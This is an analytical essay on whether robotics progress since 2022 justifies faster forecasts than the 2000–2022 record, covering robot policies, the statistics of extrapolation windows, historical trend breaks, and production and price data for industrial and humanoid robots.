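# Forecasting Robotics: Does the Pace Since 2022 Justify Faster Projections Than the Record of 2000 to 2022?

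## What is being forecast, and the two ways of extrapolating it

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Its products include welding arms in car factories, robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis and two-legged humanoids. The forecast with the largest economic stakes is when robots will do most of the physical work that people do now, such as stocking shelves, wiring buildings, cleaning kitchens and repairing machines.

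To estimate that date, forecasters usually take some measure of past progress, calculate its rate and project it forward. A *long-window forecast* uses the average rate since about 2000, while a *recent-window forecast* uses only the rate since 2022 or later. The two methods can put the same event decades apart, because progress looks slow from 2000 to 2022 on most measures and much faster since then on some. The choice between them depends on whether robotics has gone through a *trend break*, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress rather than a few good years.

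### Capability, deployment and production

"Progress" here can mean *capability*, what robots can do in tests; *deployment*, what they do in paid or daily use; or *production*, how many robots manufacturers build. Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate, is a convenient way to compare their speeds.

Production of humanoid robots, measured by shipments, is doubling about every six months. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, close to 300% more than a year earlier (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). For capability, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 robot control programs on simulated tasks. It estimates that the odds of success on a given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) doubled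 every 8.5 months on average between December 2022 and October 2026. For deployment, the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that the number of industrial robots at work in factories grew by 9% in 2025, to 5 million (IFR, *Press Releases*, 2026). At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years.

So the doubling time of "robotics" is six months, eight and a half months or eight years, depending on the measure. The comparison is rough, since most of the 5 million factory machines are of a different kind from the humanoids, and anything that starts from a small base can grow quickly. The production count is also uncertain. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 for the same six months, nearly twice Counterpoint's. It also reports that manufacturers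 are putting their robots to work on *trial* factory lines, so a humanoid that has shipped may not yet be in regular use.

### Scripted arms and autonomous robots

The industry uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Many machines that meet this definition are completely blind. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2026 survey of what robots can do, gives the example of an arm made by the Japanese firm FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times by replaying stored movements. This works because engineers designed the production line to deliver every frame to the same spot at the same angle, so the arm doesn't have to locate it.

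An *autonomous robot* perceives, decides and acts without a human steering it or a fixed script to follow. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks goods out of storage pods, qualifies because it has to handle a book and a bag of sweets differently and encounters them in no set order. According to Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots now in use don't meet this definition, so the 5 million figure is a poor measure of autonomy.

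*Teleoperation* is the remote control of a robot by a person. Videos can mislead anyone who judges progress from them, because a teleoperated robot and an autonomous one can look identical on film. Epoch AI noted, for instance, that a demonstration of 1X's household humanoid watering plants did not appear to be autonomous. Companies can also use teleoperation openly in deployed robots. Loki Robotics, which runs cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, acknowledges that people took over in many unusual cases.

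### How engineers programmed robots before about 2022

In 2010, an engineer who wanted a robot to pick up a mug would usually have built a chain of separate, largely hand-written programs. A perception program searched the camera image for the mug and estimated its position and angle. A planning program used that estimate and a geometric model of the arm to compute a path for the gripper that avoided the table and the other dishes. A control program converted the path into motor commands and corrected small deviations many times a second. An error in the first program's position estimate could carry through the others and cause the robot to topple the mug. If the mug were replaced with a glass jug, which cameras detect poorly, the engineer might have to rework most of the chain.

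Robotics researchers also used machine learning well before 2022, but mostly for one task or a small family of tasks. They would gather examples of, say, grasping, and train a *robot policy* on them. A robot policy is the program, now usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into movements. It takes in the current camera image (and perhaps an instruction), outputs a small movement for the robot to carry out, then repeats with a new image. A policy trained this way could be very good at its task but was little help with the next one, for which the researchers had to collect new data.

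All this fitted Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child.

### What changed

The newer method is to train one policy on broad data, then adapt it to particular tasks. An early landmark was Google's *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, December 2022). The researchers spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 human demonstrations with a fleet of 13 robots, covering more than 700 instructions such as opening a drawer or placing a can upright. They trained a single network to imitate all of them. The policy carried out instructions from its training set 97% of the time, and on instructions outside that set it did 25% better than the next best method.

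Seven months later, *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term the field now uses, *vision-language-action model*, for a robot policy that is built on a model pretrained on images and text and that outputs movements. Brohan, Brown and colleagues started from a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from images and text on the web to answer questions about pictures. They wrote each robot movement as text, using a string of eight whole numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for how far it should open, and one to signal that the task was over. They divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps, then trained the model on robot demonstrations in this notation, mixed with the original web material.

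Training on web data let RT-2 put an object on a particular number or icon, though no robot demonstration had taught it to, and pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. This widened the set of things the robot could sensibly be asked to move, but its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data. That limit matters a good deal for how far one should expect the method to go.

Two other designs have since joined it. A *world-action model* is a robot policy that also predicts how the scene will change. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one version, in which a video model generates a likely future and a second model works out which movements would bring it about. This approach is attractive because robot demonstrations are scarce and video is plentiful.

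In a *language-model agent*, a general-purpose AI model commands the robot directly, without a trained robot policy. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) distinguishes agents that write short programs calling ready-made perception and control functions from newer ones that output gripper or joint commands themselves. According to *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents understand varied scenes and remember past events but judge gripper positions poorly, and the robot stalls while it waits for them. Trained policies (vision-language-action and world-action models) move quickly and smoothly on tasks they have trained for but fail when conditions shift. Many current systems therefore combine agents with trained policies.

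A robot that fails when conditions change has failed at *transfer*, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. Epoch AI regards transfer as the main bottleneck, and two demonstrations by the company Physical Intelligence show why each demonstration should be checked for it. One robot unlocked a lockbox and a door with a key, which took impressive precision, but nobody has shown it opening any other lock. Another folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home it had never been in. The laundry result is far more informative about a future general-purpose robot, although folding is less striking to watch.

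There is decent evidence that the new method performs better than the old. Epoch AI cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, across 1,800 physical trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a pretrained policy with some further training matched or outperformed single-task specialists on nearly every task. But Epoch AI also reports in the same survey that the tasks autonomous robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are the simpler ones, where purpose-built systems already worked well. Pretrained policies lead on hard tasks, but they are not yet reliable enough at them for wide commercial use.

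### Why 2022, and why not some other year

RT-1 is the main reason to divide the two periods at the end of 2022. It is the earliest policy that Yang and colleagues compare, and they call it the precursor of vision-language-action models. In the years that followed, pretrained policies became the default for difficult manipulation.

Starting the new period in December 2022, with RT-1, is still a choice. RT-1 was only partly pretrained, since the components that read images and instructions had learned from non-robot data, while the part that chose movements learned from Google's own demonstrations. Anyone who thinks web pretraining was the decisive step should start the period with RT-2, in July 2023, but someone who thinks it was large-scale robot learning could start it before RT-1. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, reproduces a timeline of Google's work that runs from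 a grasping system in 2018 through a multi-task system in 2021 and two more projects in early 2022 to RT-1 and RT-2. These look like successive steps, and nothing in the sequence singles out December 2022. By then, roboticists had also been using networks pretrained on photographs for years.

The year 2022 may still be a reasonable place to divide the record, but a forecaster who picks the starting year after looking at the curve has some control over what the extrapolation will show.

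### The case for each forecast

One argument for the long-window forecast is that robotics has had waves of optimism before, and people inside a wave are poor judges of it. Lambert reported in 2023 that several prominent researchers who had lived through earlier rises and falls felt that "this wave is different". They may have been right, but we would expect people to feel that way in every wave, including those that failed.

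The better argument for using the long record is that it already includes a major breakthrough in software. Around 2012, neural networks transformed computer vision, which had been one of the main obstacles to autonomous robots. If such a breakthrough were enough to set off rapid progress in physical work, the following decade should have shown it. The average pace since 2000 reflects both that breakthrough and the things that slowed its effects: hardware that wears out, the cost of repairs, safety approval, and rare situations that nobody had anticipated. Pretraining does little about most of these problems. It is also limited by a shortage of robot data, which, as Lambert points out, can't be scraped from the web and generally has to be built. On this view, those who expect the next decade to be unlike the last two need to show why.

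Defenders of the recent-window forecast reply that an average is only informative if the process behind it continues. Before 2022, engineers advanced largely task by task, so the rate of progress depended on how many tasks they had the time and money to work through. With a shared pretrained model, one improvement can raise performance on many tasks at once, and robots also benefit from the far larger effort that goes into language and vision models. GPT-6 Astra, a language-model agent with no robot training, ranked sixth among the 44 policies that Yang and colleagues compared. Defenders argue that nothing in the record of 2000 to 2022 could have produced that result, so the old rate measures a different process from the one now driving progress.

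They can also cite computer vision as a precedent. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, that it has no predictive power, and that it seems true because researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until performance rose sharply within a year or two. A forecast made in 2011 by extrapolating the long record of object recognition would have missed that rise.

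Both sides can appeal to the same episode because they are looking at different quantities. Vision had a trend break in capability, but the robots that depended on it were deployed much later. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago, and he expects breakthroughs in general to take a long time to reach use. A recent-window forecast of capability and a long-window forecast of deployment could therefore both be correct. The two sides still disagree about whether gains from pretraining transfer to unfamiliar physical work, and about whether software was what held robots back. Both questions also recur in the debate between Cotra and Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*.

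The recent-window forecast also depends on whether "the recent pace" means the pace since 2022 or since mid-2026, because the two differ greatly in simulated tests. Yang and colleagues use an Elo scale, on which 120 more points double the odds of success on a given task. Their best policy of October 2026 scores 500 points above RT-1, a gain of about 130 points a year since December 2022. Since June 2026 alone, the best score has risen at a rate of about 730 points a year. If today's best policy succeeds half the time on a simulated task, the best policy would reach 99% in about six years at the first rate and about thirteen months at the second, though the second rate is based on only four months of progress.

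## How much past to use: the statistics of extrapolation

Growth rates measured over four months and over 26 years are both estimates that can mislead. Luck has a large effect on the four-month rate because it rests on so little data, while the 26-year rate may average in years when progress worked differently. A simple model lets us quantify and compare both kinds of error.

### The error of a forecast

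One way to model a measure of robot performance, such as the number of boxes a robot unloads in an hour, is as a random walk with drift. The model uses the logarithm of the measure, so that equal steps represent equal percentage changes. In this model, the logarithm rises by an average of g a year, and each year's change also includes a random part with a standard deviation of s. The effects of the random part are permanent, so if an unexpected breakthrough puts robots ahead of trend in 2024, they start 2025 from the higher level.

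To forecast t years ahead, one starts from today's level and adds t times the estimated growth rate. Even someone who knew g exactly would miss, because t years of new random changes accumulate, with a variance of s²t. In practice g has to be estimated by averaging m past years, which gives the estimate a variance of s²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by t, so it adds s²t²/m. Altogether:

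variance of the forecast error = s²(t + t²/m)

When a forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back (t > m), most of the error comes from not knowing the rate. For a ten-year forecast, the standard deviation of the error is 3.7s with 26 years of data, 5.9s with four years and 17.6s with four months. These figures assume that g never changed, which is the best case for using the whole record.

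Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a version of this formula and tested it. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they started from past dates, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 forecasts this way and compared them with the actual costs.

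The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly changes would produce. Fast years tended to follow other fast years, and the same was true of slow years. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change.

They also tried trends estimated from 4, 8, 12 and 16 years of data. The longest window gave the most accurate forecasts, and the errors shrank with window length roughly as they would if growth rates were constant. Some of the 53 technologies had trend breaks, but these weren't large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. This is probably the best general evidence for using long windows.

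It is less clear how far this carries over to robotics. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, whereas the argument about robots is mostly about capability. Most of their 53 technologies are chemicals, and none is a robot. They also dropped technologies that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which removes some cases where a promising trend stalled. Even so, they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

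### When to discard the old record

Now suppose there was a trend break. The record contains m old years and n recent years, and at a known date between them the growth rate changed by d. Someone who averages only the recent years gets an unbiased estimate of the current rate, with an expected squared error of s²/n. Pooling all the years cuts the random error to s²/(m+n), but m of those years had the wrong rate, and they pull the average off by md/(m+n). The expected squared error of the pooled estimate is therefore

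s²/(m+n) + m²d²/(m+n)²

Setting this equal to s²/n and solving for d gives the rule. The recent window has the smaller expected error when

d > s√(1/m + 1/n)

The horizon t cancels because it multiplies both estimates. The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and recent averages. A difference usually has to be about two standard errors to count as statistically significant, so a forecaster can be right to switch to the recent window before the difference reaches that threshold.

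The threshold is 0.54s with 22 old years (2000 to 2022) and four recent ones, and about 1.75s with a four-month window, where n is 1/3. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate that costs fell by about 0.10 a year on the log scale, with an s of 0.15. A four-year window would be justified if the true rate of decline had risen above 0.18 a year, but a four-month window only if it had risen above 0.36.

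However, d is the *true* change, which nobody observes. The observed difference between the two averages includes chance variation, which makes it larger on average. Correcting for this raises the threshold by a factor of √2, so as a rule of thumb the observed difference should exceed 0.77s for the four-year window and 2.5s for the four-month one.

The fields that developed these methods usually work with far more than four data points. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. Pooling them puts the estimate off by half the change, as the formula above implies. With that much data, the threshold is only 0.09s, so almost any real break is worth acting on.

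The derivation assumes that yearly changes are independent, but Farmer and Lafond's results suggest they aren't. Using their carry-over of 63% raises the four-year threshold from 0.54s to about 0.7s. The problem is worse for the four-month window, since all four months could easily reflect the same piece of luck, such as one laboratory's unusually good model.

A forecaster can also use both periods but weight them differently. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes work by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich showing that, after a sudden break, the best forecast gives every old observation one weight and every recent observation another. In the robotics case, if the true change is exactly at the 0.54s threshold, the old average should get a weight of 42%, well below the 85% it gets from pooling and well above the zero it gets from using the recent window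 alone.

The same work concludes that there is no fully satisfactory way to choose windows or weights. It also warns about short windows from calm periods. Before the financial crisis, models estimated on a few quiet years understated how turbulent markets could be. Someone who estimates both g and s from a boom in robotics may likewise get a growth rate that is too high and error bars that are too narrow.

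Simulations give somewhat more support for letting the data choose the window. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tested this on artificial series, using regressions whose inputs have to be estimated. It found that forecast errors were generally close to those from the full sample, and that relative errors were lower by at least 0.28 when the series contained a break or a gradual change. Selecting a window this way requires enough past forecasts to see which window length has been working, and robotics has hardly any from after 2022.

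### Searching for the date of a break

The other assumption was that the date of the break is known beforehand, which it usually isn't. Someone looks at a curve, notices that it gets steeper around a certain point, and measures the rate from there.

Searching a record for a change in pace can produce breaks where none exist. Suppose a technology's true growth rate never changes, but each four-year stretch of its history has a 5% chance of looking unusually fast by luck. Over 24 years, which contain six such stretches, the chance that at least one looks fast is 26%. Real searches also include overlapping stretches of different lengths, which raises the chance further. So does trying several measures of progress and reporting the one with the clearest bend.

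Searching for the start of a new trend also exaggerates the size of any change it finds. The average annual log change is the last log value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so only the two endpoints affect it. An unusually low starting point therefore raises the estimated rate, and a low point followed by a rise is what people notice as the start of something new.

When a break date is chosen by looking at the data, the remedy is to require stronger evidence of a break or to choose the date on other grounds. December 2022 meets the second standard fairly well because the case for it rests on how RT-1 was built and trained, although other dates were available. The break found in simulated benchmark data in June 2026 needs either a similar justification or more months of data that were not used to choose its date.

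### How often trends jump or bend

A forecaster's expectations before seeing any robotics data also matter. If technologies often change pace, weak evidence of a trend break may be enough, but if they rarely do, the forecaster should require much stronger evidence.

The largest collection of cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the ratings of chess programs. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it reached 100 years, and robust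 if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of total progress. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figures as a loose upper bound. But some of the records go back thousands of years, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the yearly rate may be too low for modern technology.

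For robotics, these jumps are the wrong thing to count. If a field began to progress five times as fast, each yearly record would be only four years ahead of the old trend, and no discontinuity would appear in the tables at all, although after a decade the difference would be enormous. The more relevant figure is in Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, who reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at least once. Some of the changes were very large:

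| Trend | Associated development | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book production in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |

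Trend breaks are common enough that nobody should rule one out for robotics. But the count of 15 out of 38 covers whole histories and comes from a sample chosen for dramatic cases, so the chance that a given technology changed pace in a given four-year period must be far lower.

In 14 of the 15 cases, a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore be a sign of more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Fast progress doesn't always follow a jump. The Egyptians went from 13-meter structures to a 146.5-meter pyramid in about a century, and then people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years.

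How often a trend jumps also depends on what it measures. AI Impacts found 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 per trend in everything else. It found no large discontinuities in the six measures of how well a product did its main job. A robot's top running speed is a feature in this sense, so a jump in it would be less surprising than a jump in the number of kitchens cleaned per dollar.

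Both sides of the robotics debate use computer vision as a precedent, but its advance in this collection is smaller than one might expect. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labeling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. That trend was based on just two years of contest results, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### The choice of scale

All of this assumes that the forecaster has picked the right scale, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of window. AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship of the 1850s, was either about 400 years or 11 to 13 years ahead of its time on the same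 data, depending on the assumed growth curve.

If a robot's success rate rises from 50% to 90% in one period and from 90% to 99% in the next, the gain falls from 40 percentage points to 9. But the odds of success rise from 1 to 9 and then to 99, a ninefold increase followed by an elevenfold one, so by that measure progress speeds up slightly. A forecaster could therefore use the same two periods to argue for a slowdown or an acceleration, with correct arithmetic either way.

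Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time seems to help less. Wright's law holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on Wright's law with simple time trends and found that the two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The best-known forecast that depends on a linear scale comes from the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he proposed asking experts who had spent 20 years in some part of AI how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability, and whether progress was accelerating. He asked about each field as it was defined 20 years earlier, because one can always find areas of great progress by defining them in hindsight. Typical answers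 were 5 to 10%, with no acceleration. At 5% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years.

Two of the later answers concerned robots. In 2014 Aaron Dollar told Hanson that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level in 20 years. By the same arithmetic, human-level grasping would be more than 1,900 years away. In 2016 Jeff Legault put robotics at 5%. Both had noticed acceleration, though Legault only over the previous five years, and a linear extrapolation doesn't account for it.

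The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), Hanson's sample of about 15 experts implies a median wait of 372 years from 2020. The same calculation on a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gives 36 years. Hanson suggested that the gap arose because the survey included people with less than 20 years in their fields. The results partly fit that explanation, since answers from those with under ten years' experience implied 24 years and answers from those with at least 20 implied 142. But the latter group had only eight people, and 142 is still far below 372. Veterans may have a better sense of the obstacles. Most of the progress may also have been recent, in which case averaging over a longer career makes the pace look slower than it now is.

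The main objection to the method is that progress may be exponential on the scale that matters. A quantity that has to double ten times, once a year, has reached only 3% of its target after five years. A linear extrapolation from those five years would put the target another 160 years away, when it is only five years away. The inputs to AI research have grown roughly exponentially. If the available computing power grew a thousandfold during the experts' 20 years, then "the same pace" for another 372 years would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶, and it is hard to believe that human-level ability requires that much growth.

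The linear version has also fared poorly since then. In 2013 Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in 20 years. At that rate, it would get there in about 2093. Language models already match or exceed most people on most of the tasks the field was working on then.

Hanson's reply, at least for jobs, is that ability may grow exponentially while its economic effects grow linearly. Econlib (2011) quotes Hanson describing automation as a "slow, methodical" process that chips away at human jobs over many decades. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* explains how this could work. Suppose that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to take them over, and that they are spread evenly over, say, 20 doublings of machine ability. If ability doubles every two years, machines take over 5% of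 jobs every two years, and displacement grows linearly for 40 years.

This is a good argument, but it depends on jobs varying widely in how much computing power they need. Reason summarizes the opposite possibility, raised by the writer Martin Ford, that many jobs may need roughly the same amount, so machines could take them over in quick succession. Econlib adds that the bottom of a long S-curve can look like a straight line for quite a while. Even if Hanson is right about jobs, that doesn't support the 400-year estimate, which was about ability.

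Extrapolating the trend in automation doesn't settle the matter. A speaker on the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* points out that AI has so far automated so little of the economy that extending the trend would put full automation centuries away. The speaker doesn't believe one can literally extrapolate to full automation.

Robin Hanson still defended the survey in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that researchers who have worked on the same problems for 20 years know which obstacles remain, while people asked about AI in general rely on simple theories and forget the messy details. But he said this depends on the problems, tools and incentives staying broadly similar: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant."

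Whether that condition holds for physical work is disputed, because those who favor forecasting from recent years argue that pretraining changed the regime. If they are right, robots may become able to do many jobs at around the same time, and a straight line fitted to the years before 2022 would be of little use in predicting it.

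## Prices, quality and production counts

Economic statistics are the longest continuous record of robots. They cover prices, sales and the number of robots in use, mostly for preprogrammed factory arms. Much of the numerical argument that robotics advanced slowly from 2000 to 2022 is based on these statistics.

### The quality of Japanese industrial robots

Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, made the most direct attempt to measure how fast robots improved. They estimated the average quality of industrial robots from Japan, for a long time the world's largest producer, between 1990 and 2018. Their method treats the price of a robot as its quality multiplied by the price of one unit of quality, so that

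quality = average price of the robots sold / price of a robot of constant quality

If the average price of a robot rises by 3% in a year when the price of a robot of constant quality falls by 2%, average quality must have risen by about 5%.

The denominator is a quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots that the Bank of Japan has published since 1990. When a new model replaces an old one, the bank tries to remove the part of the price difference due to a change in quality. For the numerator, Fujiwara and colleagues divided sales by units in the Japan Robot Association's records for each combination of industry and application, such as arc welding in car factories. This gave them 8,266 prices. The median in 2018 was 3.6 million yen, or roughly $33,000.

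Combining these prices into one index takes some judgment, because a few very expensive robots can dominate an average. Fujiwara and colleagues built the index in three ways. Their *index number approach* uses averages and medians, sometimes weighted by sales, and some versions keep only the middle 10% of price changes. The *stochastic approach* treats each category's yearly price change as a trend common to all robots plus noise, and estimates the trend by regression. The *structural approach* assumes that each category's share of buyers' spending depends on its price relative to the overall index, estimates that relationship, and finds the index value at which the shares add up to 100%.

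This produced twelve versions of the quality series. On average, quality rose by 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2009 and fell by 2.0% a year from 2010 to 2018. The Bank of Japan's index fell until 2010 and then stayed almost flat, while the average price of the robots sold kept falling. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that cheaper, lower-quality robots were spreading.

The slowdown is less certain than the average suggests. In the two structural versions, which best account for robot types entering and leaving the market, annual quality growth rose from 0.8% in the 2000s to 1.0% in the 2010s in one and fell from 1.2% to 0.3% in the other. All twelve versions show slow improvement in the 2000s, but the size of the later slowdown varies among them.

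The Bank of Japan's adjustment also has a problem. In 2008, the bank measured changes in quality by changes in production cost for nearly half of the general-purpose machinery in its index, a category that includes robots. Suppose cheaper parts let a manufacturer build the same arm for 5% less and sell it for 5% less. This method would record a 5% drop in quality and no change in the quality-adjusted price, even though the buyer got the same robot for less money. Cheaper parts could therefore explain both the flat index and the apparent fall in quality. Fujiwara and colleagues recognize the problem but reply that Japanese manufacturers' profit margins probably didn't rise in the 2010s. That doesn't seem to answer it, since the arm in the example gets cheaper with no change in the margin.

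The study's omissions matter more for forecasting. It measures the machine that the manufacturer sells, so it excludes the engineering work of fitting a robot into a production line, often a large part of the cost. It also excludes software. In a later column about the study, Fujiwara and colleagues say that it does not capture the wider range of uses that better algorithms make possible. If a new robot policy lets an existing arm fold laundry, the arm's measured quality will not change, and its price may not either. The kind of trend break that defenders of the recent-window forecast describe could therefore be almost invisible in this series, even if someone extended it to 2026.

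Prices still matter for deployment. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) used Japanese robot prices from 1978 to 2017 and found that falling prices increased the number of robots. Falling prices also increased employment, because the industries that adopted robots became more productive and expanded. A forecaster who assumed that more robots mean fewer workers would have wrongly predicted a fall in employment.

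### Industrial robots installed and at work

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation's figures go back far enough to compare the two periods directly. The growth rates below are compound annual rates calculated from its rounded counts.

| | 2000 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year, 2000–2022 | Growth a year, 2022–2025 |
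|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed during the year | 99,000 | 553,000 | 600,000 | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Robots at work at the end of the year | 750,000 | 3.9 million | 5.0 million | 7.8% | 8.6% |

Annual robot installations show no sign of a recent acceleration. They first passed half a million in 2021, then hardly changed until 2025, when they rose by 11%. The number of robots in use kept growing because factories added far more each year than they retired. However, the recent growth rate of installations depends heavily on the starting year. The International Federation of Robotics' *Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide* (2024) gives 541,302 installations for 2023, and starting from that figure nearly doubles the rate, to about 5% a year.

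The two growth rates give similar forecasts for the number of industrial robots at work. Projecting the 2000–2022 rate forward gives about 15 million in 2040, and projecting the rate since 2022 gives about 17 million. The federation's outlook is similar, with 806,000 installations expected in 2029, which implies growth of just under 8% a year from 2025. That may be a little cautious, since the federation's forecast of 575,000 for 2025 was too low.

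Even the 11% rise in 2025 came almost entirely from China, where installations grew by nearly 60,000, or 20%, to 354,000. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. The pace of deployment in this market seems to depend more on where companies are building factories than on new robot capabilities.

Robot use could also grow substantially without any new capability. According to IFR figures from November 2026, the world average is 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. Reaching the Korean level worldwide would require about seven times as many robots as now, which would take more than 20 years if the number grew 9% a year.

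So the slow rate is real for scripted arms. It has continued through the first three years of pretrained robot policies, but scripted arms don't use those policies. If pretraining does change factory work, the change may not appear in these statistics until years later, once manufacturers have bought many of the new machines.

### Production by type of robot

The picture changes when one counts other kinds of robot. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated production in 2025 for five types and the trend from 2022 to 2025:

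| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |

Robot arms are the oldest of these markets. Manufacturers were already building them in large numbers in the 1990s, and production grew slowly until the 2010s, when China's industrial expansion sped it up. Growth can therefore accelerate even in a mature market, although here the cause was demand.

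Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one. Companies buy quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance, so at least some of the demand comes from work the robots do. Low prices have also helped sales. Chinese manufacturers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600. The Japanese price index for robot arms shows no comparable drop.

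Denain and Rivière call the growth rate of humanoid production anomalous for two reasons. Production started from a base of only a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. That demand could run out before demand for productive humanoids replaces it. Still, they don't dismiss the trend altogether. Humanoid production has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and manufacturers have not yet invested much in automated production lines, which would make further growth easier.

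Professional service robots, which companies buy for jobs such as moving goods, may be a better guide to demand for robots outside the factory cell. IFR reports that shipments grew by 24% in 2025, to almost 250,000, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. If that rate continued, shipments would double in a little over three years, growing much faster than those of industrial arms but far more slowly than those of humanoids. However, this is only one year's growth, and the category includes machines with very different degrees of autonomy.

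### What manufacturers could build by 2030

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would be building about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière checked whether manufacturers could get enough parts. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not limit production, because the world already makes them in enormous numbers. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision *reducers*, the gear units between a motor and a joint. A reducer lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

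A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The fairly simple design in this calculation uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. If humanoid production doubled every six months from 16,000 in 2025, it would reach that ceiling around the beginning of 2028. Robots with dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers, which would lower the ceiling.

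The limit on production can rise, since making reducers requires micrometer tolerances but not the clean rooms that chip factories need. Denain and Rivière think supply could support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030 if current expansion plans hold.

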